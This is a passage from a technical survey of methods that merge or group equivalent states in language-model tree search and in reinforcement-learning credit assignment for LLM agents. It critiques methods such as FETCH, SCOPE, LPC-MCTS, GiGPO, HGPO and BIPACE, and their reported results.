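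The high similarity is partly expected because all these continuations address the same problem. The final answers give some independent support, since partial solutions with more similar continuations tended to lead to fewer distinct answers. The average rank correlation was moderate, near −0.5, and leaves much of the variation in answers unexplained.

### Aggregation in games and planning

A similar problem arises in planning when outcomes depend on chance. In a game with dice or cards, one action can lead to many states, and the search rarely sees the same state twice. Hostetler, Fern and Dietterich (2014) merged such states in *State Aggregation in Monte Carlo Tree Search*. They bounded the loss in performance from merging states with similar values, and confirmed in experiments that merging can improve UCT when samples are limited. A text search branches because the model can phrase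 a step in many ways, not because of chance outcomes, so it merges the choices themselves.

In the same year, Jiang and colleagues introduced AS-UCT, which forms groups automatically during the search by merging states with nearly matching rewards and transitions. *Time-critical and confidence-based abstraction dropping methods* (2025) describes a successor, Elastic MCTS, which forms groups the same way but drops them at a fixed point and continues in the original tree. *Sample-Based Tree Search with Fixed and Adaptive State Abstractions* (Hostetler, Fern and Dietterich, 2017) studies groupings that change as the search proceeds. Changing the grouping over time fits the pooling rule that groups should become finer as samples accumulate.

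Strict matching finds few states to merge, even in planning problems. According to Schmöcker, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Discovering state equivalences in UCT search trees by action pruning*, a later method, OGA-UCT, easily finds equivalent state-action pairs but almost no equivalent states.

Fu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Monte Carlo Tree Search with Probability Tree State Abstraction*, loosened the match by making it probabilistic. Their method works inside game-playing programs of the MuZero family, which search with a learned model of the game. It compares two paths of equal length that start from the same parent. At each node, it converts the estimated action values into probabilities, giving higher values higher probabilities. The closer the two sets of probabilities, the more likely the method is to merge the paths. When it merges them, it deletes the path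 with the lower value and adds its visits to the other's.

For a tree that grows evenly, Fu and colleagues bound the total error from merging by

$$\log_{|A|}(N_s+1)\,\zeta,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $N_s$ is the number of simulations and $\zeta$ is the largest loss that the merging rule allows. With 4 actions and 255 simulations, this is $4\zeta$. The bound requires a transitive rule, which always merges $x$ with $z$ if it merges $x$ with $y$ and $y$ with $z$. For other rules, the bound is $|A|-1$ times as large, here $12\zeta$. A random rule is transitive only some of the time, so the smaller bound does not strictly cover their own method.

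The rule also ignores how good a state is overall. A state whose two actions are worth 0.9 and 0.7 gets the same probabilities as one whose actions are worth 0.4 and 0.2, so the method counts them as a perfect match. Long paths also merge too easily. By definition, two paths match only if all their nodes match, but the formula gives the probability that at least one pair of nodes matches. At the setting used for the Atari games, two paths of three perfectly matching nodes merge with probability 0.97. Requiring all three pairs to match would give 0.34.

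Despite these flaws, the method removed 10% to 45% of the branches, and training on seven game and control tasks was on average 2.6 times as fast as without merging. It is unclear how much of this speedup came from merging, because two exact rules that removed only 1.5% and 2.8% of the search space still gave average speedups of 2.2 and 2.0. In Pong with only 10 simulations per move, some of the other rules merged the wrong states and the player got worse. On the largest Gomoku board, merging sped up learning but did not noticeably improve the final level of play.

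### Merging paraphrases in language-model search

Wang and colleagues' FETCH method (*Don't Get Lost in the Trees*) merges next steps that the model sampled from the same partial solution. It embeds each new text, then uses agglomerative clustering to join the closest texts and clusters until those that remain are more than a set distance apart (0.15 by default). Each cluster becomes one node. A verifier, a network trained to score partial solutions, scores every member, and the node takes the highest score. When the search selects the node, it extends the members in order of their scores.

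Wang and colleagues retrained SimCSE on about 100,000 pairs of steps per dataset to make it more sensitive to numbers. They tried labelling the pairs by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the two steps were equivalent. They also tried sampling one or two continuations from either state and comparing the probabilities that the policy assigned to them from each state. They treated the states as identical if these probabilities differed by less than 0.02 on average, and as distinct if they differed by more than 0.08.

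The second way resembles on-policy bisimulation, since it compares what the policy would do next. As written, it can treat different states as identical when steps are long. A step of 20 tokens that each have a probability of 0.8 has a probability of only 0.012. Even if the same step is impossible from the other state, the difference stays below 0.02 and the pair counts as identical. Dividing by length in some way would avoid this, but the formula doesn't do so.

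The two kinds of labels worked about equally well in practice. On 200 pairs of grade-school steps, similarity scores from the retrained embeddings correlated with human judgements at about 0.88, up from 0.46 before retraining. On competition problems, the correlation rose from 0.41 to only 0.66, so the embeddings are less reliable on harder problems.

The next table shows what merging alone did to four kinds of search. The grade-school test has 1,319 problems and the competition test has 500.

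| Search | Grade-school accuracy | Tokens per problem | Competition accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first | 82.4% → 83.6% | 2,470 → 880 | 38.2% → 38.0% | 6,510 → 2,890 |
| Beam | 82.8% → 83.2% | 1,550 → 1,170 | 37.8% → 38.4% | 6,500 → 6,360 |
| A*-style tree search | 81.8% → 82.5% | 550 → 480 | 37.2% → 37.8% | 2,680 → 1,580 |
| MCTS | 83.8% → 84.5% | 10,700 → 3,030 | 37.4% → 38.0% | 59,000 → 20,300 |

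The savings are large for best-first search and MCTS. Beam search saves least because it extends a fixed number of texts whether or not they are duplicates. The changes in accuracy are too small to mean much, since the standard error of each accuracy is about 1 point on the first test and 2 points on the second. On a third test with altered grade-school problems, accuracy rose for two searches and fell for the other two.

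Without merging, best-first search hardly justified the tokens it used. Using the same verifier to pick the best of 10 complete solutions reached 81.9% accuracy on the grade-school problems with 830 tokens, a third of what the search used without merging. With merging, the search used about as many tokens as picking the best of 10 and was 1.7 percentage points more accurate.

FETCH does not pool rollouts across merged nodes, and its rule of taking the highest score is a poor one for assigning credit because it makes the value estimate worse. Suppose four paraphrases all have a true value of 0.80 and the verifier's scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average of the four scores would have an expected value of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.05, while the highest would have an expected value of 0.90. Yet Wang and colleagues found that taking the highest score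 gave better search accuracy than averaging and used fewer tokens. They suggest that it helps the search to reach promising states first.

Final accuracy is also a weak test for false merges. When Wang and colleagues clustered with the original embeddings, which often miss differences in numbers, accuracy was 82.7%, no lower than without merging. They also varied the distance threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 and saw little change. A search can merge A with D, the text with the false total of 350 pencils, and still reach the right answer as long as it extends A first, but an overseer who gave both texts the same value would reward D's error.

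The second half of FETCH targets the values directly. It trains the verifier partly on its own estimates for later steps (a form of bootstrapping) and averages the scores of two verifiers. In best-first search on the grade-school problems, this raised accuracy from 82.4% to 84.7% but reduced token use by only 9%. Adding merging brought the total reduction to 65% but raised accuracy only to 85.2%, so most of the accuracy gain came from the better scores.

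### One value for all the wordings

Lee and colleagues merge next steps before the search explores any of them. Each step is a sub-question that the model then answers, such as how many pages someone read yesterday. A small language model, DeBERTa, checks whether two sub-questions imply each other. If they do, they go in the same cluster. The check gives a yes or no, so there is no distance threshold to tune.

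Each cluster has one value and one visit count. The search also favours clusters that the model gives a high total probability, on the principle that a thought the model produces often is more likely to be right. It extends only the most probable wording in the chosen cluster.

The wordings therefore share an estimate based on evidence from only one of them. If A represents both A and B, the estimate is of A's value, and its error for B is the true difference of 0.02 plus any noise in the estimate. Merging saves the computation needed to explore B, but it makes the estimate for A less noisy only if the search uses that computation to explore A further. The values are also not success rates, because the rewards combine the model's own evaluation of each step with the step's probability.

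This method made 36% to 51% fewer calls to the language model than RAP, an earlier tree search with the same prompts, across three models each tested on 400 grade-school mathematics problems and 400 school science questions. Accuracy changed by −0.5 to +3.1 points, with a standard error of roughly 2 points for each figure. Favouring probable clusters was also new, so merging may not account for all the gains.

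Lee and colleagues' full system, SEAG, reduces the number of calls further by first sampling 10 complete solutions and searching only if the answers disagree too much. With Llama3-8B on the mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 85.0% to 86.0% and cut the number of calls from 83 to 42. A majority vote over 10 solutions already reached 84.5%.

### Deleting near-duplicates

*Chopping Trees* (2025) takes a cruder approach called SSDP. It uses an off-the-shelf embedding model to compare the next steps sampled from the same partial solution, and groups those with a cosine similarity above 0.75. In each group, it keeps the step that a reward model scores highest and deletes the others. That step keeps its own score, so no value estimate is shared.

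The method builds on DPTS, a search that extends many branches in parallel. The table compares the two on grade-school and competition problems.

| Model | Grade-school accuracy | Seconds per problem | Competition accuracy | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.9% → 75.5% | 14.7 → 6.4 | 58.6% → 58.2% | 37.4 → 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% → 87.7% | 19.9 → 7.1 | 76.3% → 75.6% | 44.5 → 22.4 |
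| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.8% → 56.5% | 9.3 → 4.3 | 56.8% → 52.5% | 39.1 → 15.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% → 61.8% | 12.8 → 5.7 | 61.9% → 60.2% | 49.8 → 20.4 |

The searches ran about 2.3 times as fast overall. With the smallest model, the number of candidate steps per competition problem fell from 214 to 31. Accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, by 2 points on average, although *Chopping Trees* reports no systematic loss. If deletion had no effect, accuracy would fall in all eight by chance once in 256 cases.

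The threshold experiment supports the same conclusion. On grade-school problems with the smallest model, a strict threshold of 0.9 gave the highest accuracy, while a loose one of 0.35 was the fastest of the efficient settings. *Chopping Trees* acknowledges that deletion may remove distinct lines of reasoning, but does not count how often this happens.

Deleting a partial solution makes a false merge impossible to undo. If A and D are grouped together and the reward model scores D higher, A is lost, whereas FETCH would extend D first but keep A for later. This difference may explain part of the lost accuracy, although the two methods also differ in their embeddings, models and search procedures.

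### Spending less where the next steps look alike

Huang and colleagues leave the states separate and adjust how much computation the search uses on them. Their method computes the average cosine distance between the next steps sampled from a partial solution. If this distance is small relative to that of other states in the search, the method keeps only the two steps, out of four, with the highest value estimates and samples two continuations from each instead of four.

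They support this with a bound on the number of samples needed to estimate how uncertain the policy still is about its own final answer. To estimate this uncertainty to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to take

$$n \ge \left(\frac{2\min\{L^2U,\,R^2/4\}}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{2R}{3\varepsilon}\right)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

samples. Here $U$ measures how varied the next steps are, $R$ is the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and $L$ limits how fast the uncertainty can change between similar steps. With ten possible answers, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 95% confidence, the bound asks for 51 samples when the steps vary widely and 12 when they are all the same. The method samples four and two, so the theory supports the direction of the adjustment but not its size. Huang and colleagues themselves call it a guideline.

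When Llama3.1-8B's own confidence guided the search, MCTS used 34% fewer tokens on grade-school problems and 49% fewer on competition problems, with almost no change in accuracy. The largest saving was 90%, for Qwen3-32B on competition problems, where use fell from about 134,000 tokens per problem to 14,000. Much of that saving was possible because the original search was wasteful. When a process reward model guided the same search, it used 28,000 tokens before the adjustment and 18,000 after it, with 84.0% accuracy both times.

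An overseer cannot tell from agreement among the next steps alone whether a state's value is high or low. A policy that always repeats the same mistake from some state has no uncertainty about its answer, yet its value there is zero. Drawing fewer samples is still justified in that case, because more would only confirm the failure.

### Sharing visit counts and keeping values apart

UCT keeps a visit count and a value estimate for each branch, and only the visit count causes the problem with paraphrases. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore propose LPC-MCTS, which shares visit counts between similar branches but keeps their value estimates separate. The method needs neither clusters nor a separate embedding model.

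The counts come from a small network attached to the language model. Each time the model writes a token during the search, the method pairs the model's hidden state with a fresh random list of $+1$s and $-1$s, and the small network learns to predict the list. If the same hidden state occurs $n$ times, the best prediction is the average of its $n$ lists, and the squared entries of that average have an expected value of $1/n$. A prediction close to zero therefore indicates a familiar state, and the reciprocal of its average squared entry estimates the count. Similar hidden states get similar predictions, so exploring A should also raise the count of B. To get one count for a whole branch, the method averages over the least familiar stretches of its text.

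Zhang and colleagues prove what separate counts cost in an idealised case. Suppose the possible steps fall into groups, the members of a group have equal values, and the best step has no paraphrases. Let $m_c$ be the number of wordings in group $c$ and $\Delta_c$ the amount by which its value falls short of the best. After $T$ choices, the total reward lost is approximately

$$2\ln T\sum_c \frac{m_c}{\Delta_c}\ \text{ with separate counts} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\ln T\sum_c\frac{1}{\Delta_c}\ \text{ with shared counts}.$$

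If every inferior strategy has five wordings, counting each wording separately leads to five times as much loss in the long run as counting them together. The same ratio holds for tree search under similar assumptions.

The proof does not cover groups whose members are not equivalent, but we can work out what happens from the selection rule. If A and D share a count, they always get the same bonus, so the search chooses between them by their average results alone. A's first rollout fails with probability 0.2. If it does, and D has had at least one success, A's average stays at zero and the search never returns to A. D's value estimate remains correct, unlike in hard merging, but A's stays wrong because it rests on a single rollout. The learned counts are never exactly equal, so the effect would be less extreme in the real method.

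Using LPC-MCTS instead of standard MCTS in both training and testing raised average accuracy on five sets of competition problems from 27.8% to 32.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.1% to 66.5% for Qwen3-4B. On question-answering tasks with a search engine, the gains were about 2 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these tasks offer less to explore, since the search trees for them averaged 1.8 effectively different branches at the first level, compared with 4.1 in mathematics.

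One experiment isolated the effect of the counts at test time by keeping the trained model fixed and replacing only the counts. The counts accounted for 3.8 and 2.7 points in mathematics. But the counting network does not learn during testing, so a branch's count stays the same however often the search visits it. Exploring A eight times no longer raises the count of B, or even of A. The gain therefore shows that favouring steps that were rare in training helps, not that paraphrases shared evidence during the search.

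Direct tests found that branches shared counts only modestly. The similarity of two branches' embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.25 to 0.36 with the closeness of their counts. After 16 updates on one branch, counts rose by 5.5% for other branches with the same reasoning pattern and fell by 3.2% for branches with a different pattern. Both changes are in the right direction, but the paraphrases are still far from being treated as one state.

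### Merging steps to label them cheaply

In step labelling, the merged values are themselves the labels, so errors in them are labelling errors. *SCOPE* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) labels steps without extra rollouts by merging equivalent steps across complete solutions. It samples 64 solutions to each problem with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and a larger coding model translates every step into Python. A program then standardises the variable names, sorts the terms of sums and products, and evaluates constant expressions. Two solutions share nodes until their normalised code first differs. A node's value is the fraction of solutions passing through it that are correct.

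This grouping is still fairly fine-grained, with 65.5 nodes for every 100 steps, or about 1.5 steps per node. One reason is that 27.3% of the steps contain no calculation and translate only into comments, and Xu and colleagues give each of these its own node. Because branches never rejoin, such a step also keeps the steps after it separate from those on other branches. Many late steps therefore get their value from a single grade, as they would without merging.

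For the best version of their reward model, Xu and colleagues convert the values into hard labels, so a node is labelled correct if at least one successful solution passes through it. In an incorrect solution, the first step labelled wrong is where it departs from the last correct solution it had matched. That step may not be the real error, because an unusual but sound step is also labelled wrong if the solution fails later. They used only problems that the model solved more than 75% of the time, which makes such mislabelling less likely because there are many correct solutions to match.

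On a sample of 100 problems, SCOPE took about a twentieth of the GPU hours that Math-Shepherd's procedure did. Sampling the solutions for SCOPE took 192 GPU hours, and translating them into code to recognise equal steps took 280. The final dataset has 196,000 solutions with 1.4 million step labels.

A reward model trained on these labels averaged 64.9% accuracy on six mathematics tests when choosing among 8 candidate solutions. The published Math-Shepherd reward model averaged 60.0%, and a model trained on human labels averaged 63.9% (calculated from the six results; Xu and colleagues report 63.0%). A majority vote among the 8 candidates reached 64.7% without any reward model, so using the new reward model improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points over voting.

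ProcessBench is more relevant to an overseer. It tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a flawed solution and accept sound solutions, and the F1 score combines the two success rates. SCOPE scored 54.4, close to the 56.5 of the model trained on human labels and well above Math-Shepherd's 31.5. The gap with Math-Shepherd also reflects different underlying models, so the variants that Xu and colleagues trained themselves are better evidence about merging.

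| Steps share a node if they have | Nodes per 100 steps | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same wording | 92.0 | 64.0 | 50.6 |
| the same code | 79.5 | 64.7 | 53.6 |
| the same normalised code | 65.5 | 64.9 | 54.4 |
| the same normalised code, with all comment-only steps treated as equal | 54.0 | 64.3 | 44.6 |
| the same normalised code, with comment-only steps left out | 30.8 | 64.6 | 44.6 |

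Moderate merging improved both F1 and best-of-8 accuracy. Merging further lowered F1 by almost 10 points but best-of-8 accuracy by no more than 0.6 points. Best-of-8 accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the drop in F1, which is a reason for caution about the search results above, since they rely only on final accuracy.

The coarser groupings made the reward model too lenient. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, the share of flawed solutions in which it found the first error fell from 31.4% to about 16%, while the share of sound solutions it accepted rose from 62.2% to about 70%. Hard labels help to explain this, because one success marks the step as correct for the whole group, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. The steps without calculations also include decisions such as which identity to apply, so treating them as equal or skipping them hides errors of method.

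Translation into code can also hide arithmetic errors. Xu and colleagues instruct the coding model to do all calculations in Python. In their worked example, the step 30 × 20 = 600 becomes a product of two variables, and the number 600 does not appear in the code. If the coding model treated the pencil problem likewise, both A and D would become 15 times 24. D would then share a node with A, and its false total of 350 would get A's label. Running the code and comparing its result with the number in the text would catch this error with almost no extra computation.

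## What has grouping states done in the training of language-model agents?

SCOPE needed a coding model to identify when two steps in different solutions were the same. Matching steps is easier for agents that act in a simulated environment, because different attempts often reach exactly the same observation. Since 2025, a series of training methods has used these repeated observations to assign credit to individual steps. The simplest method compares steps taken from the same observation, and it raised success rates on a common benchmark by about ten percentage points. Later methods made the groups finer or coarser, with further reported gains that are smaller and less certain. None of these studies measured whether the credit was accurate.

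### From one grade per attempt to a comparison at each step

Most of this research uses ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The agent gets a goal, such as putting a clean mug in a cabinet. At each of up to 50 steps, it reads a description of what is in front of it and chooses an action. Apart from a small penalty for invalid actions, the only reward comes at the end. The prompt contains the goal, the current observation and usually the last two or four observations and actions, but not the full history. In a typical training iteration, the agent makes 8 attempts at each of 16 tasks.

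GRPO compares whole attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ ends with reward $R_i$, every step in it gets the credit

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that task. GiGPO, from the 2025 paper on group-in-group policy optimization, adds a second term for each step. It collects all the steps, from all attempts at one task, at which the agent read exactly the same observation. The return of a step is the final reward, discounted by a factor of 0.95 for each step that remained. The step-level credit is this return minus the group's mean return, divided by the group's standard deviation, and GiGPO adds it to the credit from GRPO.

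Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the mug task. Attempts 1 and 2 succeed (reward 1) and attempts 3 and 4 fail (reward 0), so GRPO gives +1 to every step of the successful attempts and −1 to every step of the failed ones. Attempts 1, 2 and 3 all pass a counter with a dirty mug on it.

| Attempt | Action at the counter | Outcome | Return | GRPO credit | Step-level credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
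| 1 | picks up the mug | succeeds 4 steps later | 0.81 | +1 | +1.14 | +2.14 |
| 2 | opens a drawer | succeeds 14 steps later | 0.49 | +1 | +0.16 | +1.16 |
| 3 | opens a drawer | fails | 0 | −1 | −1.30 | −2.30 |

Attempt 4 never reaches the counter, but it reaches a shelf that no other attempt does. The step at the shelf is therefore in a group of its own. Its return is also the group's mean, so the difference is zero, and would be even if the attempt had succeeded. Grouping therefore adds nothing to the −1 that GRPO gives every step in the attempt.

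The example also shows two problems that don't involve singletons. Attempts 2 and 3 took the same action in the same place, yet their step-level credits are +0.16 and −1.30, because each return includes everything that happened later in that attempt. The second problem is that dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how far apart the returns are. In any group of two with different returns, the credits are +1 and −1, whether one attempt failed or just finished a step later than the other.

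Even so, GiGPO clearly outperformed GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.8% success on ALFWorld for GRPO and 89.5% for GiGPO. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Liu, 2026) reports 75.8% and 85.5%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the gains were 7.6 and 10.8 points, respectively. Some of the improvement may come from GiGPO's discount, which rewards quick solutions and which GRPO lacks, and these comparisons do not separate its effect from that of grouping states.

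### Equal observations with different histories

Suppose the task is to put two remote controls on an armchair. In one attempt, the agent looks at an empty shelf after delivering the first remote. In another, it looks at the same shelf without having found either. The observations are identical, but the first situation is much closer to success. GiGPO compares the two steps anyway, so the action in the second attempt gets less credit because the agent had made less progress before it. The agent may also behave differently in the two cases, because it can read its recent history.

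He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, tried to measure this error. They formed stricter "Oracle" groups, whose steps share both the current observation and the history in the agent's memory. They found that GiGPO's credit deviated noticeably from the credit computed with these groups, and GRPO's deviated much more.

He and colleagues call the deviation "bias", but some of it must be sampling noise, because oracle groups are usually small and the reference credit therefore depends on a few outcomes. Oracle groups can also be too coarse. If the agent remembers only four steps, its recent history can look the same whether it delivered the first remote ten steps ago or never found it.

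Requiring steps to match on history as well as the current observation sharply reduces the number that can be compared. In ALFWorld, 97% of steps shared their current observation with at least one other step, but only 54% had a match when the two preceding observations also had to agree, and 19% when the four preceding observations did. In WebShop, the figures were 90%, 40% and 9%. Training failed when He and colleagues used Oracle steps alone.

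Their method, HGPO, therefore uses several groups for each step. The largest, $G_0$, contains all steps with the same current observation. $G_1$ contains those that also share the previous observation, and so on up to $G_K$, so each group lies inside the one before it. HGPO computes a credit $A_k$ in each group as GiGPO would and averages them:

$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k A_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{(k+1)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} (j+1)^{\alpha}}.$$

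With the default $\alpha = 1$ and a memory of two steps, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If a step's credits in the three groups are +0.9, +0.3 and −0.2, its final credit is their weighted average, +0.15. HGPO leaves groups with zero credit out of the average.

This resembles partial pooling, but the weights depend only on how much history matches. A group of two with a long shared history gets more weight than a group of thirty with a short one, even though its average is far noisier. He and colleagues suggest weights based on uncertainty as future work. They also prove limits on the bias and variance of the combined credit, assuming that credits from different groups are uncorrelated. That assumption is false because all of these credits contain the step's own return and the groups share members. The lower limit on the variance depends on the assumption, but the upper limit holds without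 it because a weighted average can't vary more than its most variable part.

The next table gives their success rates on ALFWorld, for familiar kinds of task and for tasks outside the training distribution.

| Model and memory | GiGPO, familiar | HGPO, familiar | GiGPO, unfamiliar | HGPO, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, two steps | 90.2 | 92.8 | 84.8 | 90.2 |
| 1.5B, four steps | 93.3 | 94.9 | 91.5 | 92.1 |
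| 7B, two steps | 93.3 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| 7B, four steps | 95.6 | 96.0 | 95.2 | 94.9 |

HGPO helped the small model most. For the larger model with four steps of memory, it gained 0.3 points on familiar tasks and nothing on unfamiliar ones. Giving the agent more memory helped GiGPO about as much as HGPO's regrouping did. A training software update that left the algorithms unchanged raised GiGPO's score with the 7B model and two steps of memory from 89.8% to 93.3%, more than the gap between GiGPO and HGPO.

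The weights had no consistent effect. With the small model, equal weights did better than the default with two steps of memory (94.3% against 92.8%) and worse with four (92.1% against 94.9%). When Fan and Liu ran both methods themselves, HGPO scored 2.3 points higher than GiGPO on ALFWorld and 2.0 points lower on WebShop.

### How many steps have nothing to be compared with?

Other researchers saw the opposite fault in GiGPO, that exact matching leaves too many steps in groups of one. Fang and colleagues found that these singletons made up 36% of the total early in training on ALFWorld and 30% later. In the BIPACE paper, Wang and colleagues found that 34.2% of GiGPO's groups were singletons at iteration 10 and 20.7% at iteration 140. With BIPACE's grouping, these shares fell to 17.3% and 14.1%.

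These percentages overstate the problem, because a singleton group holds one step while other groups hold many. Over the first 130 iterations, 27.3% of GiGPO's groups were singletons and the average group had 7.5 steps, so singletons contained only about 4% of all steps. This fits He and colleagues' finding that 97% of steps share their observation with another step. Fang and colleagues describe their 30–36% as a share of steps, but it is probably a share of groups too. BIPACE reduced the share of steps in singletons from about 4% to about 1.5%, and a change that affects one step in fifty is unlikely to explain a gain of several points in success rate.

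A step can also share a group with other steps and still get no useful comparison, because agents often return to the same state within an attempt and a group may consist of several visits by one attempt. *Back to the Definition*, the September 2026 paper whose error analysis was discussed earlier, reports that up to 60% of steps under GiGPO receive reward information from only one attempt. If that attempt failed, all the returns are zero and so is the credit.

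Fan and Liu found that 44.5% of steps in ALFWorld and 33.7% in WebShop got zero credit from comparison with other steps in their history-matched groups. Since nearly all steps share at least their current observation with another step, most of these were probably grouped with steps that had identical returns. Coarser groups can help if other attempts at the task ended differently, but no grouping within the task can produce a training signal if every attempt failed.

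Fang and colleagues tried to eliminate singletons by removing group boundaries. Their method, ProxMO, compares each step with a weighted average of the returns from all attempts at the task. The published formula uses the steps at the same position in each attempt. A step's weight grows with $e^{\text{similarity}/0.1}$, where similarity is computed with TF-IDF, a standard measure of shared words that counts rare words more heavily.

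As written, the formula includes the step itself in the average, with a similarity of 1. If the seven other attempts each have a similarity of 0.5 to the step, its own return gets 95% of the weight, and subtracting the average leaves less than 5% of the difference between its return and the mean of the others. At a similarity of 0.9, about 72% of that difference remains. With ProxMO, step-level credit therefore shrinks gradually instead of dropping suddenly to zero, but a step without close neighbours still gets almost none.

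ProxMO reached 94.5% on ALFWorld with the 7B model, 5 points above GiGPO in the same study. It also adjusts the credit for whole attempts according to the difficulty of the task, but at the published settings this changes the credit by at most 2.3%. The soft comparison therefore probably matters more, and removing it lowered performance more than removing the difficulty adjustment did.

### How BIPACE groups by hidden state and action

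BIPACE changes both the grouping and the comparison within each group. After the agent's 8 attempts at a task, the method works as follows.

1. It runs each step's prompt through the language model again and records the hidden state at the last token. For the 7B model it uses the eighth layer from the end.
2. It goes through the steps one at a time. A step joins the group with the nearest centre if the cosine distance is at most 0.10, and otherwise starts a new group.
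3. It sorts the steps in each group by the action the agent took. The step-level credit is the action's average return minus the group's.
4. It adds this credit to the one from GRPO.

The hidden state reflects the whole prompt, including recent history. BIPACE can therefore separate steps that share an observation but differ in history, and merge steps whose observations differ only in wording, but it is not guaranteed to do either correctly.

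At the counter in the mug example, both attempts that opened a drawer now get the same credit. Their average return is 0.24 and the whole group's is 0.43, so each gets −0.19. Only one attempt picked up the mug. When an action occurs only once in a group, BIPACE subtracts the average return of the other members from that action's return, which here gives +0.57.

Near the end of training on ALFWorld, 80% of steps used the same-action average, 18% used the fallback and 2% were singletons. In 42% of the groups with several members, the agent had always taken the same action, so the action's average equaled the group's and the credit was zero. That is correct, because an action that the policy always takes can't be better than the policy's average. GiGPO would have given those steps credit for later luck, so a larger share of steps with nonzero credit is not always an improvement.

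The choice of layer has a weaker justification. For the 1.5B model, Wang and colleagues chose the layer from which a simple classifier could best identify the six types of household task, as long as the resulting groups were neither too few nor mostly singletons. But BIPACE only groups states from attempts at the same task, so a layer's ability to distinguish task types doesn't help. Useful groups would have to separate promising situations from unpromising ones within a task, which the selection criteria did not measure.

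### How much of the gain comes from grouping?

Wang and colleagues report these success rates for the 7B model. TextCraft is a text game in which the agent crafts items from a list of recipes.

| Method | Which steps it compares | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none, only whole attempts | 77.6 | 66.1 | 76.5 |
| GiGPO | same observation | 90.8 | 75.2 | 87.0 |
| HGPO | same observation, with more weight on shared history | 95.4 | 78.5 | 87.5 |
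| BIPACE | similar hidden state, with an average for each action | 97.1 | 79.7 | 91.1 |

The ALFWorld and WebShop scores for the first three methods come from earlier papers. For BIPACE, each ALFWorld score is the best of about 30 checkpoints on a set of 128 tasks, averaged over three training runs. This overstates the true success rate because each checkpoint's measurement is noisy. GiGPO reached 93.3% or 95.6%, depending on the agent's memory, when He and colleagues trained it with newer software, so BIPACE's lead may be much smaller than it appears in the table.

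The TextCraft results are more comparable, because Wang and colleagues ran every method there with the same code. BIPACE led HGPO by 3.6 points and GiGPO by 4.1. Each method had three runs, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points between runs, so these leads are about two standard errors.

To find out which part of BIPACE was responsible, Wang and colleagues changed its components one at a time on ALFWorld.

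| Grouping | Step-level comparison | Success |
|---|---|---|
| same observation (GiGPO) | own return with group average | 90.8 |
| hidden state | own return with group average | 93.0 |
| hidden state | own return with steps whose responses open differently | 95.8 |
| hidden state | own return with steps that took other actions | 93.0 |
| hidden state | same-action average with group average | 97.1 |
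| shared character sequences | same-action average with group average | 95.4 |

Changing only the grouping raised success by 2.2 points, and the comparison within each group accounted for the other 4.1 points of the 6.3-point gain. The 2.2 points are doubtful because the GiGPO score comes from the earlier paper. He and colleagues later measured 93.3% with two steps of memory, and grouping by hidden state alone would show no gain over that score.

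The last row is a control that tests whether the hidden states matter or any coarser grouping would do. It groups prompts by the character sequences they share. It scores 1.7 points lower than grouping by hidden states, so most of BIPACE's score doesn't depend on them. The table doesn't include the same-action average applied to GiGPO's exact groups, which would show how much the better comparison achieves without any new grouping.

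In the third row, Wang and colleagues identify an action by the first eight tokens of the agent's response. But the prompt tells the agent to reason before it acts, so those tokens are normally the start of its reasoning rather than the action. If these openings vary a lot, the method compares each step with nearly all the others in its group, whatever action they took. It still scored 2.8 points higher than the version that used the actual actions, so a method can evidently do well in training without identifying the actions that deserve the credit.

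The test of the grouping threshold is equally hard to interpret. With one training run per setting, success was 94.5% at a cosine distance of 0.05, 97.7% at 0.10, 96.1% at 0.15 and 94.5% at 0.20. The best and worst scores differ by four of the 128 tasks. The choice of tasks alone gives each score a standard error of 1 to 2 points, and training adds more variation. The results suggest that no setting in this range severely reduces success, but they can't show that 0.10 is best.

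### Joining the attempts into a graph

The methods described so far use only the outcomes of attempts that pass through a group of states. A trajectory graph also uses information from other attempts about the states that come next. Each distinct observation is a node, and each action is an arrow from one node to the next.

SALT, an early method of this kind, uses little of the graph's structure. According to *Back to the Definition*, it averages GRPO's credit over attempts that took the same action between the same two states. A transition that occurs only once keeps its original credit. GraphGPO rewards each action by how close it brings the agent to a successful end, measured by the length of the shortest path in the graph.

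GRAFT, the method that *Back to the Definition* introduces, estimates a value for every node. It fixes the values of final nodes at 1 for success and 0 for failure, then works backwards through the graph:

$$V(u) = \gamma \sum_{a} \hat\pi(a \mid u) \sum_{v} \hat P(v \mid u, a)\, V(v).$$

Here $\hat\pi$ and $\hat P$ are the observed frequencies of actions and next nodes, and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99. A step from $u$ to $v$ gets credit $\gamma V(v) - V(u)$, which is the advantage defined at the start, with a discount added.

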